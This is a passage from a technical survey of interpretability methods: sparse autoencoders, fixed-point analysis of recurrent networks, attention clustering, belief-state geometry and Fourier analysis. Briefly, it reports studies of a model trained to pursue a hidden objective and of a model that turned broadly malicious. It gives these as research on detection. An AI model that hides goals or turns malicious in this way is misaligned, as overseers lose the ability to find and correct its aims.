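For 64 dictionary vectors combined eight at a time, $N$ is about two trillion. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 50 active at once, $N$ is about $10^{152}$, but researchers train SAEs on at most billions of activation vectors. The formula gives a sufficient number of points, and the true requirement may be far lower. In small simulations, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of $N$ was nearly always enough. Nobody knows how many points a language model's activations would require.

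Lack of variety in the data may be the bigger problem, because features often occur together. For each feature, the combinations in which it occurs must have no other feature in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that deciding whether a given dictionary meets the basic uniqueness condition is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to check large dictionaries.

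A uniqueness theorem also does not establish whether training finds the unique solution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data will learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The two runs need the same objective and enough data for their losses to approach the same average. Training has to get close to the best solution, and every best solution has to contain the same features. More data can help the losses approach that average, but it cannot make the features unique if different best solutions contain different ones.

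Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful result. They assume that a model's representations consist of $M$ "atomic" features, that at most $K$ are active at a time, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must use at least $2K$ features on some input. They compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", but then has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree" on seeing a tree by itself. They acknowledge that the result does not prove that atomic features exist. Their assumption about combinations is also at least as demanding as Garfinkle and Hillar's.

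### Features that depend on the random seed

Besides proving theorems, one can train an SAE twice and compare the learned features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one with the highest possible total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

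By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The most similar feature in the other SAE was largely unrelated. So a feature's absence from an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. This matters for safety because some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous.

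Feature overlap between runs depends heavily on the details of training. In the same study, longer training increased the overlap between seeds and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found overlaps above 90%. Ghosh's group varied the amount of data, comparing the features from small runs of a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with those from a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstructions were close to the reference in both cases. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

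One explanation is that some unstable features are different descriptions of the same subspace. Many different sets of directions can describe one subspace, so two runs can learn different vectors for it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The vectors learned for these 20 still tended to fall in similar subspaces from run to run. For features like these, the subspace is reproducible, but the individual directions an analyst might name depend on the starting weights.

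Peng and colleagues argue that the field has been too pessimistic. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The same comparison for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gave at most 15% and usually 0%. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew, apparently splitting into narrower ones, and then came back in a still larger SAE. Their theory predicts this, since a big enough SAE has room for both the general feature and the specific ones.

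These findings conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose found that the features shared by all nine seeds were those that fired most often, and in Peng's theory SAEs also recover the most common features first. But 70% of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary in the study, so the result doesn't show how stable the rest are. Embedding models may also be easier to describe this way than the inner layers of a chatbot.

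### Different encoders find different shapes

Besides the random seed, the choice of encoder affects which features an SAE can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that the nonlinear step in several common encoders moves the pre-activations to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this set contains all vectors with no negative entries, and TopK also limits them to at most $k$ non-zero entries. They use these sets to work out where in activation space a feature can be active, and therefore which kinds of concept a single feature can pick out.

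| Encoder | Region where a feature is active | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from the origin | Concepts with more than $k$ dimensions |
| SpaDE | A neighbourhood of a learned point | Concepts that distance does not separate |
| Matching pursuit | Depends on which features it has already picked | Closely overlapping concepts at the same level of a hierarchy |

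Their own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from the input to a set of learned points instead of taking dot products, and turns the distances into a sparse list of weights that sum to one. In a first test, they placed clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept, some close to the origin and some further out. They scored features with F1, which reaches 1 only when a feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one, which no straight line could separate from the rest. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

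Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each occupying between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small $k$ worked for all five. On image features from DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the cleanest features for all ten classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as gas pumps and French horns.

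These tests favour SpaDE, since its designers built it around the two properties they were testing. The tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a language model usually has many features active at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE. Their main point, that an SAE may fail to find a concept because of its encoder, still holds. Language models, for example, encode the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, which no single direction can capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how an ordinary SAE can still represent such a shape with a group of directions that together span the space containing it, though an analyst who reads those features one at a time will miss the circle.

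Hierarchies of features cause a different problem. Suppose one feature means "starts with the letter L" and another means "the token lion". The general feature should also be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is higher for two active features than for one. The SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the general direction to the specific feature's vector and leaving the general feature off. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who tests the "starts with L" feature will then find that it stays off for some words that start with L, with no apparent reason.

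Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, went back to signal processing for a remedy. Matching pursuit is a sparse coding algorithm from the early 1990s that picks one feature at a time. It starts with the whole input as the residual $r$, finds the dictionary vector $D_j$ with the largest dot product, and subtracts that vector's contribution:

$$r \leftarrow r - (D_j^\top r)\,D_j .$$

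It then repeats this step on what is left, the residual. In the earlier example of two vectors 60 degrees apart, it would pick the first feature with strength 1, leaving a residual of zero, so the false reading for the second feature would never arise. Costa's group built an encoder from a fixed number of these steps and trained the dictionary through it.

One test of the matching-pursuit SAE used 20 artificial concepts, 11 general and nine specific, with the specific concepts belonging to three of the general ones. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the specific concepts with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the two levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels, as long as concepts on the same level did not overlap too much. On four vision models, it also explained more of the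 variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. On CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate features for pictures and text, while the matching-pursuit SAE found more features that responded to both.

Matching pursuit is greedy, so a bad early choice stays in the code. The results for language models are still preliminary. Better reconstruction scores also don't show whether the model can use the recovered features. The next layer starts with a single matrix multiplication, so it may not be able to use a feature that an analyst can reach only through a long series of subtractions. Interventions on the model could settle this for a given feature.

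### Comparisons with simple methods

By early 2025, researchers had the more basic worry that nobody had shown SAEs beating simpler methods at a useful task. Three groups tested whether they could within a few months of each other.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 binary classification datasets and tested conditions in which a sparse, interpretable code might be expected to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes were bound to win on some datasets by luck, so the researchers used held-out data to pick the best method from a set of standard classifiers, with and without SAE probes in the set. Adding the probes made no consistent difference to the final results.

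The second study, *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. To detect a concept, the best simple method took the average activation on texts that contained it and subtracted the average on texts that did not. The resulting direction scored about 0.94, against roughly 0.70 for SAE features, where guessing would score 0.5. SAE features were also far worse than ordinary prompting at steering the model towards a concept.

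Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. No single SAE feature was adequate, and probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse on new kinds of request. In March 2025 the team, which had worked extensively on SAEs, announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

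Defenders of SAEs have challenged both how these tests used SAEs and what they measured. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov pointed out that a feature that responds to a concept in the input often doesn't change the output when an analyst increases its activation. AxBench had chosen features using descriptions of what activates them. When Arad's group chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some supervised methods. This is a good reply to the steering results, but it doesn't address the detection results.

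Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two co-authors gave a broader reply in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find concepts nobody was looking for. None of the three tests measured this ability. A 2025 exercise at Anthropic came closer. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of auditors discovered it, with SAEs among their tools. But the successful teams also had the model's training data, and the fourth did not, so it is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed.

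The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence well. It also lowers the standard that SAEs have to meet. A feature that appears with only one seed in nine can still be a valuable lead if a researcher then confirms it by other means. It proves nothing by itself, particularly since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce features that seem interpretable.

### What the laboratories use

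Laboratories do not publish full lists of their internal tools, but their recent work roughly follows this division. Google DeepMind favours simple methods for known targets, but in December 2025 it also released Gemma Scope 2, a large open collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so an analyst can follow what the MLP computes as well as what the activations encode. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on transcoders that span several layers.

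Both Anthropic and OpenAI have used SAEs to investigate surprising behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad answers, and used an SAE to find a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the effect. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described episodes in which the model wavered between two answers to a maths problem, and reported that an SAE feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during some of them. In both cases the SAE helped researchers decide what to examine. The OpenAI team then steered the model with the feature and observed the change in behaviour, which is much stronger evidence of what the feature does than its label.

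## Dynamical systems and the states of a network

A sparse autoencoder treats every activation vector separately, ignoring the order in which the vectors occurred. Order matters a great deal in a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a single vector of activations from each word to the next. That vector must hold everything the network retains from earlier words. Mathematicians have long had methods for studying systems that change step by step, and researchers have used them to work out how trained recurrent networks store memories and accumulate evidence. These methods suit transformers less well. One alternative is to track how a model's predictions change from token to token, an idea from a branch of physics called computational mechanics.

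### A neuron that stores one bit

A dynamical system has a state, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and an update rule that turns each state into the next. Simon and colleagues use "dynamics" to mean training, in which the weights are the state. Researchers who study a trained network keep the weights fixed and treat the activations as the state.

A single neuron that feeds its output back into itself is enough to illustrate the main ideas. Let its update rule be

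$$x \to \tanh(2x),$$

where tanh is a smooth function whose values stay between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and then settles at about 0.957. Starting from −0.1, it settles at −0.957. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, and this neuron has three: 0 and about ±0.957.

Near a fixed point, one can replace the curve with its tangent, a step called linearisation. Each update then multiplies a small disturbance by the slope of the curve at that point, which is $2(1 - \tanh^2(2x))$. At 0 the slope is 2, so small disturbances double at every step and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size and these fixed points are stable. A stable fixed point is also called an attractor.

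The neuron can therefore store one bit in the sign of its state. Suppose its state is 0.957 and it also receives an input $u$, so that the rule becomes $x \to \tanh(2x + u)$. A single pulse of $u = -1$ moves the state to 0.72, from which it returns to 0.957. A single pulse of $u = -3$ moves it to −0.80, and it continues to −0.957. The unstable fixed point at 0 separates the two outcomes.

In a network of many neurons, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which one update of the linearised system simply multiplies a disturbance by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The network forgets disturbances for which $|\lambda|$ is well below 1 and amplifies those for which it is above 1. The time constant

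$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

is the number of steps in which a disturbance shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.17 gives about half a step, and an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives 1,000 steps. A fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others is a saddle.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Running a network until it settles will reveal its attractors but not its saddles, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, published a procedure that finds both. They worked with networks in continuous time, $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the velocity of the state, and defined

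$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2 .$$

This quantity is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else.

The analyst first runs the network on its task and picks a random sample of the states it passes through. Starting from each of these, a numerical optimiser adjusts the state, but not the weights, until $q$ stops falling. This method can find unstable points as well as stable ones, as the single neuron shows. If its velocity is $\tanh(2x) - x$, a neuron run from 0.1 goes to 0.957, but an optimiser reducing $q$ from 0.1 goes to the unstable point at 0, because the neuron moves more slowly closer to 0. The analyst then computes the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point found. In continuous time, a direction is stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. Finally, the analyst starts the network just beside each unstable point and watches where it goes.

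The optimiser sometimes stops at a state where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak also kept these "slow points", because linearisation still works wherever the linear term is larger than both the leftover velocity and the effect of curvature. A network that has to remember something for 30 seconds can store it in a state that takes many minutes to drift noticeably.

Their main example was a three-bit memory, a network with 1,000 neurons, three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the last pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. From 600 starting states, the procedure found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

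The saddles looked like the places where the network switches from one memory to another. Sussillo and Barak tested this by increasing the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle before falling back, until it crossed over to the new memory. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Hand-designed networks for storing eight patterns did not have this redundancy.

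Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 neurons to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each wave, the network's state circled an unstable fixed point, and the eigenvalues at that point closely predicted the wave's frequency, although the state never came near the point. A third network, which had to average the last two pulses it received, stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. These tasks were simple by design, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the procedure would work on harder ones.

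### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied dynamical systems analysis to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to classify each review as positive or negative. Their main example was an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned gates that control its memory) trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its state.

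They set the input to zero, which is almost exactly the average of the word vectors, and found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the output weights. At each point one eigenvalue was close to 1, so the state would stay almost anywhere along the curve, while most disturbances in other directions faded quickly. Dynamicists call this a line attractor. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

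The linearised system gives a formula for this. A word with vector $x$, read $k$ steps before the end of the review, changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^{\,k}\; r_a\,\ell_a^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x .$$

Here $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state, $\ell_a$ measures how much of that effect falls in mode $a$, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that survives, and $r_a$ is the direction in which it survives. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from beginning to end.

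The networks were mostly counting positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp reviews, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and it beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB film reviews. The line attractor explains most of the performance, but not how a network handles phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) investigated this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the next four. It again found a line attractor, along with faster modes that matched how long each modifier's effect lasted.

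Maheswaranathan's group also tested how well the linear description could replace the network. Linearising at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. The errors built up over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task needs little more than linear updates. A researcher can learn from the linear description what kind of computation the network performs, but the description is not accurate enough to replace the network.

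*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier work in which the attractors for $N$ categories form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A position inside the simplex records how the evidence so far divides among the categories.

### Motifs that several tasks share

A network trained on many tasks might learn a separate mechanism for each. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, waits, and then responds in that direction. Another task requires a response in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies which task to perform.

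For the delay, the networks used a ring of fixed points and stored the direction as a position on the ring. During the delay the ring lay in dimensions that the output weights ignore. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into dimensions that they read. To find out whether it was really the same ring before and after, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs,

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\mathrm{memory}} + \alpha\,u_{\mathrm{response}},$$

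and searched for fixed points as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A ring was present at every step and moved smoothly. Blending the signals for two different tasks gave similar results when the tasks required the same kind of memory.

Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable structure a dynamical motif. Limited capacity does not seem to explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs. Some pairs of tasks shared none. The relevant fixed point jumped instead of moving smoothly between a task that called for an immediate response and one that called for a delayed response in the opposite direction. The researchers caution that blending the inputs differently might still reveal a connection.

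Ablations supported the account. Silencing one cluster of neurons harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. It also greatly changed the fixed points during the response, but not while the stimulus was present. Such clusters were easy to find in networks whose neurons could take only positive values. In networks with tanh neurons, similar clusters existed as directions that did not line up with individual neurons, so silencing neurons one group at a time would have missed them.

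These tasks suit fixed-point analysis particularly well. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that their inputs stay constant within each phase, so each phase has its own fixed points to examine. In language, the input changes with every word, so a fixed point for one word may not be a fixed point for the next.

Driscoll's group compared tasks within one network. Comparing two networks is harder, because they may have different numbers of neurons, and most measures of similarity between representations look only at the shape of the cloud of activations. Two networks could trace the same circle, one moving 10 degrees per step and the other 20, and such a measure would find them identical. In 2023 Mitchell Ostrow, Ila Fiete and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis to detect the difference. The analyst combines each recorded state with several earlier ones, which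 makes a linear rule a better approximation, and fits a matrix that predicts the next combined state from the current one. The distance between two networks with matrices $A$ and $B$ is then

$$d(A,B) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A - C B C^{-1}\rVert_F ,$$

where $C$ ranges over rotations and reflections and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. No rotation can turn a 10-degree step into a 20-degree one, so the two circular networks are about 0.25 apart.

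*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applies the method to networks that, like Driscoll's, build a task from simpler parts. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) offers a quicker version, and *Beyond DSA* (2026) offers another way to match the two systems. Another variant, InputDSA, is designed to separate a network's own dynamics from changes caused by its input, which matters for language for the reason given earlier.

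### Transformers, where depth replaces time

A transformer also changes its residual stream step by step, but each step is a layer with its own weights. If one layer applies $\tanh(2x)$ and the next applies $\tanh(x/2)$, the first leaves 0.957 unchanged but the second sends it to 0.45. A fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next, so an analyst cannot study the whole network through the fixed points of a single update rule. The residual stream also has few steps in which to settle, because transformers typically have between 10 and 100 layers, as *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) notes.

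Some mathematicians have simplified the problem by giving every layer the same weights and treating depth as continuous time. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) modeled each token as a particle that the other tokens attract through attention, and proved that the particles tend to gather around a few limiting objects. The initial tokens determine where these objects are, and the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine whether they are points or larger shapes.

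*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) works on a sphere, which stands in for the rescaling step that keeps a transformer's vectors at a fixed length. In a simple form, the equation of motion is

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}\,V x_j\Bigr), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}} .$$

The $a_{ij}$ are attention weights, $V$ is the value matrix, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. A larger $\beta$ concentrates each token's attention on the tokens most like itself.

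With only two tokens and $V$ equal to the identity, the angle $\varphi$ between them follows

$$\dot{\varphi} = -\frac{2\sin\varphi}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)}} ,$$

so it always shrinks unless the tokens are exactly opposite. At 90 degrees with $\beta = 1$, it shrinks by 0.54 radians per unit of time. With $\beta = 10$, it shrinks by only 0.00009, because each token now almost ignores the other.

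Larger systems behave similarly. In three or more dimensions, tokens on the sphere eventually gather at a single point for any $\beta$. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves this when $V$ is the identity and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model. In its simulations, the tokens first form several clusters that last for a very long time. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) studies such long-lived arrangements in the limit of very many tokens that start almost evenly spread over the sphere, and works out how their structure depends on $\beta$.

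A real model in which all tokens had merged would make the same prediction after every word, so only the long-lived clusters could be useful to it. This does not establish that trained models form clusters for that reason. Training gives each layer different matrices, and most of the theorems leave out the MLPs, which can push tokens apart again. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) places the work in a larger literature on flocking, synchronised oscillators and opinion formation. The results are similarly general. They describe what attention tends to do when nothing else interferes, but do not identify what any particular head in a trained model computes.

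### Belief states

Another approach still treats position in the text as time, but studies what a good predictor must remember after each token. Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, defines this exactly. The predictor can be in the same memory state after two different histories only if both imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

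The cleanest case is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The observer's belief state is a row vector $\eta$ with one probability per hidden state. After seeing $x$, Bayes' rule updates it to

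$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is a dynamical system in which each token selects the update rule, and the rule for a given token is the same everywhere in the text.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three matching tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075. If an observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees token A, those probabilities become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, they become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B had come before A,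 the first two numbers would be swapped.

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, so the beliefs that different texts produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues could draw this fractal before training any model, and they predicted that it would appear in the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next letter.

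Their transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context of ten tokens. After training, they ran it on every possible input and used linear regression to find the map $b \approx Wa + c$ that best predicted the correct belief $b$ from the final residual stream $a$. The result closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training and held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

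Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its next-letter probabilities and the belief are linear functions of each other. A model that computes only those probabilities therefore already has all the information needed to draw the fractal.

A second process, which avoids this problem, emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on the first. The process has five hidden states, but an observer who does not know where the sequence began needs 36 different beliefs to track them, and many of these beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Shai's group measured the distances between the transformer's representations of every pair of beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained these with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances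 between next-token probabilities.

Regression could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. It recovered them only from the activations of all the layers combined, where a good fit is easier to get because there are more input variables. Shai and colleagues had expected the final layer to lose some information, since it only has to produce the next token.

If a recurrent network predicts as well as possible, its state provably contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so Shai's group present the corresponding claim for transformers as a hypothesis. The representation also need not be linear. One researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The experiments also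 do not show how a transformer computes its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that problem and interprets attention as moving information within the simplex so that the correct beliefs build up across the layers.

### From toy processes to natural text

A hidden process for English would have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, but it may be possible to compress them. If text depends on five independent hidden variables with three values each, a joint belief about them has 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers keep separate beliefs about independent variables in orthogonal subspaces, and learn this form first even when it loses information. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea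 to data produced by two interacting agents.

Large models seem to form belief states for processes presented in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The language models received no further training. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the correct beliefs, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed almost completely.

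The models' outputs were less impressive than the probe results. For the largest Qwen model, the median accuracy within each family of processes matched that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Decoders trained on the activations usually predicted better than the model's own output, so the models seem to encode more information than they use. A probe trained on one process also worked better on others than the similarity of their belief states would explain, which suggests that some of the information was not specific to one process.

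Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they substituted a suitable belief, and became much worse when they substituted an unrelated one. This is better evidence than a probe alone. But a belief determines the next-token probabilities, so changing the belief also changes those probabilities, and the effect on next-token predictions cannot by itself show that the model uses the rest of the belief.

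*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved closer to real language by hiding an artificial variable in ordinary prose. Jerpelea had Google's Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents, steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text alone and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the ring and the steered model's exact probabilities.

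A linear probe recovered those beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. For a control network, whose training text jumped at random among the eight directions, the $R^2$ was 0.41 on the same documents. The control network also had a hidden variable to track, so this result is not evidence against belief tracking in general. But only about 0.08 of the first network's $R^2$ could come from having learned the ring.

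The average activations for each of the eight directions gave clearer evidence. They at first appeared to form a ring, but Jerpelea realised that traces of the previous direction could produce a ring by themselves, because that direction was always a neighbour of the current one. He therefore used only the text before the first switch. The ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation, but a weaker circular pattern remained, and the true order of the directions fitted best out of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle. The true order did not stand out in this way in the two control networks.

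In that experiment, a researcher had built in the variable, whereas *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for simplices that a pretrained language model formed by itself. The method groups sparse autoencoder features into clusters, fits a simplex to each, and checks whether a position inside the simplex predicts the model's behaviour better than the best single feature does. Three of 13 clusters passed on points near the corners, four passed on points in the interior, and none of the artificial clusters used for comparison passed either test. Nobody knows the true hidden variables of English, so there is no ideal observer to compare these simplices with. The paper leaves open whether models track things like a word's role in its sentence in this way.

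## Fourier analysis of networks that learn to add

Mathematicians understand modular addition completely, and a computer can test a small network on every possible input. In 2023 researchers used Fourier analysis, the standard way of splitting a signal into waves, to work out how one small transformer performs modular addition. Others then found that similar networks add in different ways, and two groups disagreed about how a network solves a harder version of the task.

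### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 lie around a circle and counting past 6 leads back to 0, so 5 + 4 is 2 rather than 9.

The discrete Fourier transform writes any list of $p$ numbers as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the list. For a list $g(0), \dots, g(p-1)$ it computes

$$\hat g(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} g(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/p},$$

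and the size of $\hat g(k)$ measures how much of the wave with $k$ cycles the list contains. A list that looks complicated may consist of only a few waves.

The transform suits this task because adding a constant to every number shifts a list around the circle, and a shifted wave keeps its frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if $\chi_k(x) = e^{2\pi i k x/p}$, then $\chi_k(x+c) = \chi_k(c)\,\chi_k(x)$, so addition becomes rotation. For example, adding 5 and 4 modulo 7 means turning through five sevenths of a circle and then four sevenths, which ends two sevenths past the start.

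To turn that position into an answer, one can score each candidate $c$ by

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(9-c)}{7}\right).$$

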